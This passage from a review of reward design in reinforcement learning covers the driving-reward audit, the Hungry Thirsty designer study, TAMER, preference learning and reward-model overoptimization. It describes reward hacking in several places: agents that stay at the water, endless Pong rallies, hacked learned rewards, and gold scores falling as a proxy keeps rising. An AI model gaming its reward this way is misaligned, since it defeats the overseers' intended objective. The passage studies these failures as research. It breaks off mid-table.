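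A habit shared by 22 of 24 volunteers is unlikely to be rare, although volunteers from four organisations can't represent a whole field. Published research also suggests that the habit is common. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving programs in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They studied ten of these papers in detail and wrote to their researchers. All eight teams that described how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably.

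Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward function, discount factor, time-step length and conditions for ending a run. Readers of the other nine could not have worked out which behaviour earned the highest return, so Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers who wrote them.

### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that a designer can make on a reward function without training anything, or by only observing a trained agent's behavior. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning sign.

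| Check | What the designer looks for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of for its results | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Wrong order | Two runs that people would rank one way and the returns rank the other way | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| Wrong risk | A failure rate at which acting still earns more than doing nothing, but which people would not accept | All 9 |
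| Loopholes | Repeated bad behaviour that the reward encourages | One mild case, in a racing game |
| Missing outcomes | Results people care about that earn and cost nothing | No count |
| Double counting | One result that affects the reward twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Numbers adjusted until the agent did well | 8 of 8 teams that replied |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

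The shaping rewards in these papers rewarded cars for overtaking or for keeping away from other vehicles, and penalised them for changing lanes or straying from the centre of the lane. Each is a reasonable rule of thumb with obvious exceptions. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Among the papers they studied most closely, Knox and colleagues were sure that eight used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy.

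The check on the order of outcomes needs only arithmetic. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed that anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car. One of the reward functions they tested came from the developers of CARLA, a driving simulator, who added up five terms at each step:

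reward = metres of progress + 0.05 × gain in speed (km/h) − 0.00002 × new collision damage − 2 × increase in overlap with the pavement − 2 × increase in overlap with the other lane.

Damage runs from 0 to 1, and a total wreck lowers the reward by 0.00002, as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and arrives safely receives 1,000 for progress and 3 for speed, or 1,003. A car that swerves fully into the other lane and crashes at the halfway point receives 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while a car that stays parked receives 0.

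A car that crashes halfway misses the 500 points it would have earned on the second half of the route, so a car that can drive safely still scores higher by arriving. But a car that is certain to crash halfway also scores higher by setting off than by staying parked. This is true even with discounting. With γ at 0.99 and ten steps a second, the trip that ends in a crash is still worth about 160.

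Seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could test in this way ranked the crash above staying parked. The two that passed still tolerated a great deal of risk. One was for crossing an intersection and gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. With the delays included, a safe crossing earns 0.8, a crash earns −10.1, and a car that waits until time runs out earns −1. If p is the probability of a safe crossing, driving and waiting are equally good when

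0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p ≈ 0.83. A car that crashed on one crossing in seven would therefore earn more than a car that refused to cross. Since the crossing is only about 20 metres long, the break-even point is one collision every 110 metres.

Under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving scored the same as not driving at about one collision per kilometre. According to Knox and colleagues, driving would still score higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

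These figures depend on guesses about speeds and route lengths, but the guesses would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the reward functions to be reasonable. A more important caveat is that the designers were doing research, mostly in simulators, and weren't about to put these cars on a road. They also had a practical reason for mild penalties. If every crash is penalized heavily, an agent that still drives badly does better by not driving at all, so it may learn to do that and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true level as the car improves. If the penalty stays small, its size depends on how badly the agent drove at first rather than on how bad a collision is.

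The review found no car that drove in circles. Knox and colleagues suspect this is because a designer who sees her car circling will adjust the reward function until it stops. Such trial and error protects fairly well against faults the designer can see, but much less well against a wrong trade-off between progress and safety, which may never become visible if the simulated car always has a reasonable chance of reaching its destination.

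### Thirty designers and a hungry agent

The driving review examined finished reward functions, and most of its information about how they were designed came from the designers' own accounts. Booth and colleagues instead watched people write reward functions for a task small enough to have a known right answer.

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. They counted as experts if they had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were doctoral students, five were master's students, seven were advanced undergraduates and one was a postdoctoral researcher. They knew how the algorithms work, but few can have had long experience designing rewards professionally.

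The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, both chosen at random. The agent can move, eat or drink on each of 200 steps. A meal stops hunger for one step. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so a good agent shuttles between food and water.

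Each participant had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. While an agent trained, the participant could see its score on the task metric, its return and a map of where it spent its time. Booth and colleagues paid each participant $40 and promised another $10 to those whose final choices produced the ten best agents.

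Participants could have used the task metric itself as the reward, giving 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from it. But 29 of the 30 participants added shaping. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average.

Booth and colleagues checked whether a reward function was valid by using value iteration to calculate the best policy for the participant's four numbers and discount factor. They then compared that policy's score on the task metric with the score of the best policy for the plain reward. Because they didn't train an agent on the reward function, any shortfall came from what the participant had written and not from poor learning.

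When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. So 53% of the participants had written rewards that failed in some layouts, even though the world had a few dozen squares at most.

### A reward for drinking for ever

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, that being both is worst, and that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. The participant's reward values follow this ranking exactly.

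| State of the agent | Reward from the task metric | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry only | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking forever. The reason is clearest when food and water are in opposite corners of the smaller grid, nine steps apart. An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.3 on every step. If it sets off for the food, it earns 0.3 a step only until it becomes thirsty, and it can still eat when it arrives on only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of its trips.

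On those successful trips the agent can eat about ten times before it gets thirsty again. Each meal earns 1.0, which is 0.7 more than drinking, so it gains about 7 points from the meals. It then walks back for nine steps, both hungry and thirsty, earning −1.0 per step. That is 1.3 less than drinking, so it loses 11.7 points on the walk. Even a successful trip therefore leaves the agent almost 5 points worse off than if it had stayed at the water. On the other 61% of trips it becomes thirsty on the way and turns back without eating.

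Under the task metric, the same successful trip earns 10 with no penalty. The participant presumably meant the −1.0 to teach the agent to drink, but the agent incurs most of that penalty while walking back to the water, which it must do to perform the task well. Another participant noticed the same problem in an earlier draft and said so aloud.

The distance between the corners can determine whether a reward function works. A different participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], in the same order as the rows of the table. Each meal earns 0.5 more than drinking, and each step spent hungry and thirsty earns 0.55 less than drinking. Ten meals gain 5 points. A three-step walk back to the water loses 1.65 points, so the trip is well worthwhile. A nine-step walk loses 4.95, so a successful trip only breaks even, and the frequent failures make travelling a bad policy overall. Booth and colleagues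 found that this reward function worked in adjacent corners but left the agent at the water in opposite ones.

The program picked new corners each time a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained four agents saw at most 4 of the 12 possible layouts and may never have seen the hardest. Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments she had in mind. The comparison is apt but imperfect, because Hadfield-Menell's Alice had never thought of lava, whereas these participants knew that the corners would vary and had enough information to work out the consequences.

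### Rewards that suit only one learner

A valid reward function can still be a poor choice if the agent learns slowly from it. Designers who work by trial and error tend to choose a reward function that suits the algorithm they are using. Booth and colleagues call a reward function *overfitted* if it does better than an alternative with the learner the designer tested it on, but worse than that alternative across the wider range of learners. The term comes from statistics, where an overfitted model describes the data it was fitted to well and new data badly.

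They first measured the problem without human designers. They generated 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty by giving each of the four states one of nine values between −1 and 1 and discarding those that were obviously wrong. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the value of every action in every state, then repeated the experiment with one setting changed. They also took 107 reward functions that their human participants had tried and trained agents on them with Q-learning and three neural-network methods (PPO, A2C and DDQN).

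For each learner, they ranked the reward functions by how well the agents did on the task metric, then compared the rankings for each pair of learners. They used Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs of reward functions that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Learners compared | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
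|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A tau of 0.07 means that if one reward function beats another at γ = 0.99, the chance that it also does so at γ = 0.8 is only about 54%. A designer who has found the better of two reward functions for one learner can therefore barely predict which is better for another.

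The discount factor can greatly affect how well agents learn from a given reward function. The reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] gives −1 in every state except the one in which the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty. Over 1,000 further training sessions, agents avoided hunger on about 47 of every 200 steps during training at γ = 0.8, but on only about 6 at γ = 0.99. The reward function still describes the task quite well. Every run lasts 200 steps, so adding 1 to all four numbers doesn't change which policy is best, and the result, [0, 0, 0, 1.1], is close to the task metric. The poor performance at γ = 0.99 probably comes from the learning process. If the agent's table of value estimates starts at zero and nearly every step gives −1, anything the agent hasn't tried looks better than anything it has, and at γ = 0.99 the estimates have to fall much further before its behavior settles.

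The problem may be somewhat smaller than the correlations suggest. Each score is an average of ten agents, so chance affects the rankings, especially among reward functions of similar quality. A new discount factor can change both which behaviour is best and how fast the agent learns it. With only 107 reward functions, a tau near zero doesn't rule out a weak relationship.

The winning reward functions are more encouraging than the rankings. The best of the 5,196 at γ = 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, with 0.05 subtracted at every step. Neither change affects which policy is best. Booth and colleagues retested it with 1,000 agents at each of the other two discount factors, and it scored higher than the reward functions that had come first there. Among the participants' 107 reward functions, the unaltered task metric was the best with both PPO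 and A2C. At a learning rate of 0.25, however, the rescaled version clearly lost to a different reward function. Still, in a task where an agent can find food by wandering about, Sutton and Barto's advice to reward only the result was hard to improve on.

Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layouts. They retrained agents on every reward function these participants had tried, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had tried and rejected a reward function that did substantially better than their final choice with at least one of the three algorithms. One participant had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], with which DDQN agents avoided hunger on about 28 steps per run, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], with which they almost never ate.

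That test is easy to fail, because "substantially" means an average of only 4 extra steps without hunger out of 200, and someone with three rejected drafts and three algorithms has nine chances to fail. A stricter version averages each reward function's score over the three algorithms, and by that standard 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted. Neither version uses the participants' own settings, so a rejected draft may well have been worse for the learner they were using. That would be consistent with overfitting, but it would also mean that some of them had made a sensible choice for the problem they were paid to solve.

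Adjusting a reward function to suit one algorithm has greater consequences for research than for someone who needs one working robot. If a team invents an algorithm, adjusts the reward function until the algorithm does well, and then shows that an older algorithm does worse on the same reward function, the comparison favours the new algorithm even if it is no better. Booth and colleagues recommend, much as Knox does for shaping, that designers keep the reward that defines the problem separate from the one they adjust to suit the learner.

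### Judging states instead of adding up rewards

All the participants thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. Booth and colleagues extracted 990 short summaries from these notes and grouped them into themes. The most telling theme was how people chose the four numbers. Most (83%) considered how good it is to be in each state and gave better states higher numbers, as did the participant whose agent drank forever. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up the rewards, or that it matters how often the agent visits each state.

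Booth and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the invalid rewards was participants' failure to consider the total reward. Knox and Stone had found that lay trainers also use reward to rate how good something is. A myopic agent, which considers only immediate reward, would use both groups' rewards as they were meant. But the participants in Booth and colleagues' study set the discount factor themselves and had learned in class that the agent maximises a sum of rewards.

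Their notes make the explanation plausible, and the arithmetic of individual cases supports it, but the study can't establish how much of the failure it accounts for. If 83% of 30 people weighed up states and 14 people wrote rewards that worked in opposite corners, at least nine people did both, so the habit doesn't always lead to failure. Knowing about the problem doesn't always prevent it either. The participant who submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] had explained during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty is a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The final version still contained such a reward, and in opposite corners the agent stayed at the water.

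People may struggle to write rewards that match their intentions because the sum of the rewards depends on things that a list of states doesn't show, such as the length of the walk or the odds of becoming thirsty. Half of the participants attributed at least one of their changes to a specific fault. Others picked numbers by feel, and one chose "some arbitrary small value" for a state. Participants also cited folklore, such as the belief that the scale of the rewards matters.

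### Whether expertise helps

If experts judge states much as lay people do, their training may give them little advantage. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) came closest to testing this in *Goals vs. Rewards*, where they asked people without expertise in AI to write reward functions. They recruited the participants online, and most had never taken a course in AI.

In the main study, 15 people watched videos of a robot with a suitcase, a set of stacking blocks and a self-driving car that had to collect a passenger. After each video they had to specify an objective that would produce the same behaviour. They did this once by listing the facts that should be true at the end (a goal) and once by filling in a table of scores for taking an action while some fact was true (a reward function). The researchers used value iteration to check whether the scores led to the behaviour in the video.

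Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier to write than reward functions, but 47% of the reward functions were correct and only 18% of the goals were. People often included facts in a goal that were true only along the way, such as that the robot was holding the suitcase, which it had put down by the end. No plan can satisfy such a goal. But a reward function can include a score for holding the suitcase without harm, as long as the robot still gains by delivering it.

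Two small follow-ups removed most of the gap. When the videos highlighted the moments at which facts stopped being true, five new participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 reward functions right. With a simpler scoring table that scored only facts, 15 others got 10 right by each method. Another 15 people did the reverse task, picking the video that matched a given objective, and chose correctly more than 90% of the time for both goals and reward functions.

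In the main study, people took about 80% longer to write rewards than goals. They also rated writing rewards as more effort, at 12.7 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 9.4 for goals. Thirteen of the 15 participants found goals easier to specify.

The lay people's reward functions were correct in 47% of cases, and 47% of the students wrote rewards that worked in opposite corners, but these figures measure different things. The lay participants copied a behaviour they had just seen, in a world without chance, and their rewards had to work in only one layout. The students had to find numbers that would produce good behaviour in twelve layouts, where a random process could interrupt the agent at any step. Rani and colleagues also did not give the same test to a group of experts.

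Another difference is that an agent couldn't get stuck in a loop in the tasks that Rani and colleagues used. Of the 45 reward functions in the main study, 16 were correct but gave scores to more combinations of facts and actions than the behaviour required. The extra scores were harmless in these tasks, but if the robot could pick up the suitcase, put it down and pick it up again, the same scores could create a loop with a positive total reward. The study shows that lay people can use a table of scores to describe a sequence of steps, but it didn't test whether they would avoid the mistake that many of the students made.

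The studies give little reason to think that a course in reinforcement learning stops people from scoring states one by one. It is unclear whether years of practice do. The teams in the driving review had published at leading conferences, yet most of their reward functions failed a check that can be done by hand in a few minutes.

### Help for designers, and replacements for them

That check is the easiest aid to use. A designer imagines a good run, a bad run and a run in which the agent does nothing, then adds up the rewards for each. For Hungry Thirsty, she would have compared one trip to the food with the same time spent drinking. Booth and colleagues also suggest software that breaks the return down into its parts, so that a designer can see which rewards contribute most to it. They also mention *reward machines*, which replace a single formula with a small diagram of the stages of a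 task. These may suit people who think in steps, though nobody in their study tried them.

None of these tools helps designers decide what the outcomes are worth. For driving, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, so that the terms share a unit and need no invented weights. Much of this valuation has already been done. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. A manoeuvre that adds a one-in-a-million risk of a death would then cost $11.60, which a designer can compare with the value of the fuel and time it saves.

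Some reward terms are still hard to define. Knox and colleagues tried to define progress towards the destination as the share of the route covered. On this measure, a taxi that always stops halfway is as good as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would much prefer the second taxi. A correct term would depend on what a passenger could do where the car stopped, which the car has no way to determine.

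Another option is to have a language model write and revise the reward function, as Eureka does. This is much faster than having a person do it, but it is still the trial and error that 22 of the 24 practitioners described. Eureka keeps drafts because they worked with one learner, so the final code may be as overfitted as a human designer's. Booth and colleagues raise this concern about earlier systems that first search for a reward function and then hold it fixed while they adjust the rest of the learner. Their results also make Eureka's victories over human-written rewards less impressive, since a reward function that a person found by trial and error is not a demanding standard.

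## Experiments that use both kinds of reward on the same task

To compare an agent trained with a written reward to one trained by a person, researchers need a single measure, and they usually choose the written reward itself. In Tetris, for example, an agent that learns from the game's score earns points for clearing lines, and researchers also count lines to judge an agent trained by a person. This favours the written reward because it is already the task metric, whereas the person has to work out which behaviour would raise the metric and convey that by pressing keys. A language model that learns mathematics from an answer key has the same advantage if researchers test it with another answer key.

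In tasks with a known metric, someone has already written a valid reward function. More than half of the students in Hungry Thirsty failed to write one that was valid for every layout. Experiments on tasks with a known metric are therefore weak evidence about tasks whose aims are hard to write down. They are better evidence of how quickly an agent learns from each kind of reward and how well it eventually performs.

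### Faster learning, lower final scores

Knox and Stone first tested TAMER on Tetris and on the simulated car that has to climb a hill. A TAMER agent picks the action it predicts its trainer will reward most. Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained cars. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task couldn't program, and the researchers told none of the trainers how the agent learned. They asked the trainers to aim for the highest score, but the agents never received the score.

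Each Tetris trainer practised on two agents before training a final one for evaluation. By the third game, the final agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that had learned from the game's score.

| Learner | Lines per game at game 3 | Best lines per game | Games needed to reach the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, with a human trainer | 66 | 66 | 3 |
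| RRL-KBR | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | No learning before game 100 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy search | No learning before game 100 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | No learning before game 500 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as the human-trained agents, but it had still learned nothing long after their training had finished. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

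The table compares whole systems, because the other scores come from papers that used different algorithms, and policy iteration also started from hand-written values. Knox and Stone ran one comparison themselves, using Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action. It cleared about 30 lines per game after learning from the score for hundreds of games.

The car task was a fairer test because TAMER and Sarsa(λ) used the same description of the car's position and speed and the same simple kind of model. The written reward was −1 per step. Knox and Stone tuned one Sarsa agent to perform as well as possible over three runs and another to do so over 20. Each trainer taught three agents for 20 runs each, with the first agent serving as practice.

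On average, the human-trained cars beat the first Sarsa agent throughout. They beat the second for the first five runs and then did about equally well. Over all 20 runs, the human-trained cars needed fewer steps than either agent. The best five trainers' cars stayed ahead of both Sarsa agents, while the worst five trainers' cars did somewhat worse than the second. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other 15.

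These curves leave out the trainers' earlier practice and the researchers' 50 or more rounds of adjusting the Sarsa agents' settings. Twenty runs are also too few to show each method's final performance. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) reports that many agents with a written reward overtook the human-trained ones as training went on.

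Which result matters more depends on how much harm a mistake does. A Tetris program can lose thousands of games with almost no harm, so its final score matters more. Knox and Stone had in mind agents such as self-driving cars, which can't learn by crashing thousands of times.

### Using both signals in one agent

If people are good at getting an agent started and a written reward can take it further, an obvious step is to combine them. Knox and Stone tested eight ways to do this on the hill-climbing car. From the models of human reward learned from the 19 earlier trainers, they took the one that had produced the best car and one that had produced a roughly average car. The trainers had finished teaching, so neither model changed. A Sarsa(λ) agent then learned from the written reward for 500 runs with help from one of the models.

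The table gives the results over all 500 runs with the starting values that suited most of the methods.

| How the agent used the model of human reward | Did its influence fade on a schedule? | Result compared with Sarsa(λ) alone |
|---|---|---|
| Added the predicted human reward to the written reward | Yes | Better |
| Treated the prediction as one more fact about the situation | No | Worse |
| Used the predictions as its initial value estimates | No | Slightly better at most |
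| Added the prediction to its value estimates at all times, including while learning | No | Better |
| Gained an extra action, "do what the trainer would like best" | No | Better with the best trainer's model, much worse with the average one |
| Added the prediction to its value estimates only when choosing an action | Yes | Best |
| Let the model choose the action some of the time | Yes | Second best |
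| Turned the predictions into a potential for shaping | No | Little difference |

The two most successful methods changed which actions the agent tried but not its learning rule. Only these two collected more reward over the 500 runs than the best trainer's car did by itself. Extra practice didn't seem to make up for the missing human help, since almost all the successful combinations had better final scores after 500 runs than Knox and Stone's plain Sarsa agents had after 1,000.

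The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) uses the term *reward shaping* for adding human feedback to the reward, and *value shaping* for treating the feedback as immediate information about an action's value. The difference matters because reward shaping can make a valid reward function invalid. Suppose the docking robot's written reward is the valid −1 per step, and the model of its trainer predicts feedback of +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back. If the robot multiplies these predictions by a weight of 10 and adds them to the reward, a step forward earns −1 + 10 = 9 and a step back earns −1 − 5 = −6. Going back and forth once then earns 3, so without discounting the robot keeps doing it and never docks.

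Suppose the robot uses the predictions only to choose an action. From two steps away, its return under the written reward is −2 if it goes forward and −4 if it steps back first. Adding the predictions gives −2 + 10 = 8 for going forward and −4 − 5 = −9 for stepping back, so the robot goes forward. Each prediction affects only one choice and isn't added to the return, so the robot can't collect praise by going in circles.

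Gradually reducing the trainer's influence also lets the agent overcome the trainer's mistakes. Suppose the trainer again wrongly punishes the side door, which leads to the dock in two steps, with −1 and praises the four-step path with +1. If the trainer's rewards have weight w, the robot compares −2 − w for the door with −4 + w for the path, so it prefers the door once w is below 1. Knox and Stone reduced the weight by 2% after every run, so a weight that starts at 10 falls below 1 after 114 runs. The robot must still have tried the door at some point to learn its value.

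Adding human reward to the written reward still worked well in the experiment. The car lost a point on every step, which made loops less rewarding, and the weight on the human reward shrank between runs. A robot caught in the loop described above might have more trouble escaping, because the weight does not shrink during a run.

The human models also changed which starting value estimates worked best. Without them, Sarsa did best when all its estimates started at 0, which makes untried actions look best when every step loses a point. From the same start, an agent guided by a trainer's model tries the recommended action first, so that action's estimate falls first and the untried ones look better. Nearly every combination did better when the estimates started at about −120, because a good action's estimate then rises when the agent tries it.

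The shaping potential may have failed because it must reflect which states are better, and the models seemed to predict only which action is better in a given state. Knox and Stone add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which used only information about actions. All these results come from one task and two trainers' models. For each method with a setting such as the weight, the researchers tried four to six values and reported results for the best one, which a designer wouldn't know in advance for a new task.

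In *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Knox and Stone (2011) went on to let the person teach while the agent was learning from the written reward. The trainer can then step in whenever something goes wrong, but a weight that fades on a fixed schedule no longer works. At 2% per run, it would fall to about 0.2% of its starting value by run 300, so a trainer who stepped in then would have almost no effect. They instead adjusted the model's influence separately for different times, situations and actions. They also found that influencing the choice of action consistently worked better than altering what the agent learned from.

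### Fifteen minutes of training on Atari Bowling

The car's state is two numbers, its position and speed. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) applied the same kind of teaching to an agent that sees only the screen of a video game. It replaced TAMER's simple model with a neural network that predicts the trainer's reward from images. The game was Atari Bowling, in which the player positions a figure, releases the ball and can make it spin once as it rolls.

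Nine trainers each played two games, practised teaching an agent for ten minutes and then taught a new one for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 reward signals. Warnell and colleagues compared the agents' game scores with those of Double DQN and A3C, two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the score. After seven minutes, the human-trained agents on average outscored their trainers, and after 15 minutes they outscored a professional game tester from an earlier study. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that played better than they did, so these people could recognise play that was better than their own.

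Double DQN and A3C learned nothing useful in 15 minutes (18,000 steps at 20 steps a second), as the researchers had expected. The results after full training are more informative. After 50 to 100 million steps, which took days, several algorithms of this kind still scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270.

But the comparison of the first 15 minutes was uneven. Before the trainers arrived, Warnell and colleagues had trained part of the network on images from random play, so that it could reduce two screens of 51,200 pixels to 100 numbers. The other algorithms had to learn to interpret the screen and play the game at the same time. That disadvantage can't easily explain why they still played badly after tens of millions of steps. Warnell and colleagues suspect that the game's score gives too little information. A trainer can see that the figure is standing in the wrong place before the ball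 moves.

Human reward alone wasn't enough either. Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images for the same length of time, but the agents learned nothing useful, probably because TAMER's model was too simple to learn from pixels.

The researchers chose Bowling because conventional algorithms did badly at it. Their result shows that a few minutes of human reward can work better than a very large amount of practice with a written reward on some tasks. But one game chosen for this reason can't show how common such tasks are. The scores also depend on the algorithms available in 2017.

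### Human comparisons, simulated comparisons and the true score

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* covers a much wider range of tasks, with eight simulated robots and seven Atari games. On each task, the researchers trained some agents on the true reward, some on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons between pairs of short clips, and some on a reward model fitted to a program's comparisons. The program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so the results of the agents it taught show what an agent loses by learning from comparisons when the teacher makes no mistakes. The researchers scored all the agents by the true reward.

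Most of the human teachers were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They compared clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds for each comparison. They made 700 comparisons for a robot task and 5,500 for a game. At the American minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36, and the computing for a game cost about $25.

Many of these tasks end when the robot falls over or the player dies, and an agent can learn from the ending alone that something went wrong. The researchers also removed these endings and added penalties to the true reward instead, so that the agents could learn about failure only from their rewards.

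On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 simulated comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, and those trained with 1,400 performed slightly better. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. The games were harder. With simulated comparisons, agents matched or nearly matched those trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong, and reached a similar level more slowly on Seaquest and Q*bert. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but did not reach that level.

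On the games, agents trained on people's comparisons usually did as well as agents trained on the program's, or slightly worse. The 5,500 human comparisons were often about as useful as 3,300 simulated ones. The researchers suggest that this may be because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace, which left some parts of a game with too few comparisons. The clearest failure was Q*bert, a game whose short clips can be hard to make sense of. The agent with human teachers never got past the first level.

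People did better than the program on Ant, a four-legged robot that has to walk. The researchers had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was less useful. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained by people outscored the one that A3C trained on the true score. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely receives a reward from the game, but people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

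In both Ant and Enduro, people seem to have provided good shaping. A designer could have written a reward for approaching other cars, but she would have had to think of it, choose its size and make sure that it didn't change the best policy, while the contractors only had to pick the better clip. On Ant, though, some of the credit belongs to the researchers who told the contractors what to look for. In Enduro, the advantage of human feedback depended on the algorithm, since DQN had achieved similar results from the true score.

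Each result with human teachers comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs, so the failure on Q*bert and the success on Enduro could both be partly due to luck. One of the researchers also did the comparisons for two of the robots. Still, the 2026 experiment with eight raters supports the general finding that real teachers are only a little less efficient than simulated ones.

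The researchers then turned to behaviours for which they had no reward function. They taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, another robot to run on one leg with 800, and a car in Enduro to keep level with other cars with about 1,300. They made these comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching. The results show that human comparisons can teach a behaviour when nobody knows what formula to write, but not that people's judgements are better than a written reward, because none was tested on these behaviours.

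### All the feedback at the start

In the same study, the researchers removed parts of their method one at a time to find out what each contributed. In the most revealing test, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. The simulated teacher made as many comparisons as in the full method, so the only difference was which stage of the agent's learning the clips came from.

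The agents did badly. In Pong, which resembles table tennis, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They played very long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

The reward model had captured only part of the true reward because it was trained only on clips from early in the agent's training. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so these clips show many lost points and hardly any won ones. Comparing them can teach the model that losing a point is bad, but little about winning. An agent that maximises this reward has no reason to end a rally. If the comparisons had continued, the teacher would have compared endless rallies with the occasional winning shot and preferred the shot.

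A person who watches an agent learn can judge behaviour that didn't exist when training began, and can also change her standards as the agent improves. In this test, the simulated teacher's standards never changed, so the whole benefit came from judging new behaviour. An agent trained on the game's true score would not have needed this help, because the score already covers every situation.

However, most written reward functions aren't the true score. One written with only a few situations in mind can fail in others, just as a reward model trained only on beginners' behavior can. If the designer watches the trained agent, finds a loophole and changes the function, she corrects the reward between training runs, much as continuing comparisons correct it during a run.

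The test can't show whether real people would provide the same benefit, because they get tired and their standards change. The test used only five runs per robot task and three per game. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) also reports agents that hacked a learned reward.

In another of these tests, the researchers fitted the reward model to the true total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons. This worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely that they were hard for the model to predict. On the games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. The researchers had also found that people were more consistent when comparing two clips than when scoring each one.

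### Optimising a fixed reward model too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how long a reward model stays useful after it stops receiving new judgements. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. The gold model compared pairs of answers from a language model, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models to 90,000 of its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

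The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score from the small model kept rising. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised language model's answers have moved from those of the original. Its square root is d. They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

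gold score = d(α − βd),

where α measures how quickly the gold score rises at first and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level when d is twice that. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
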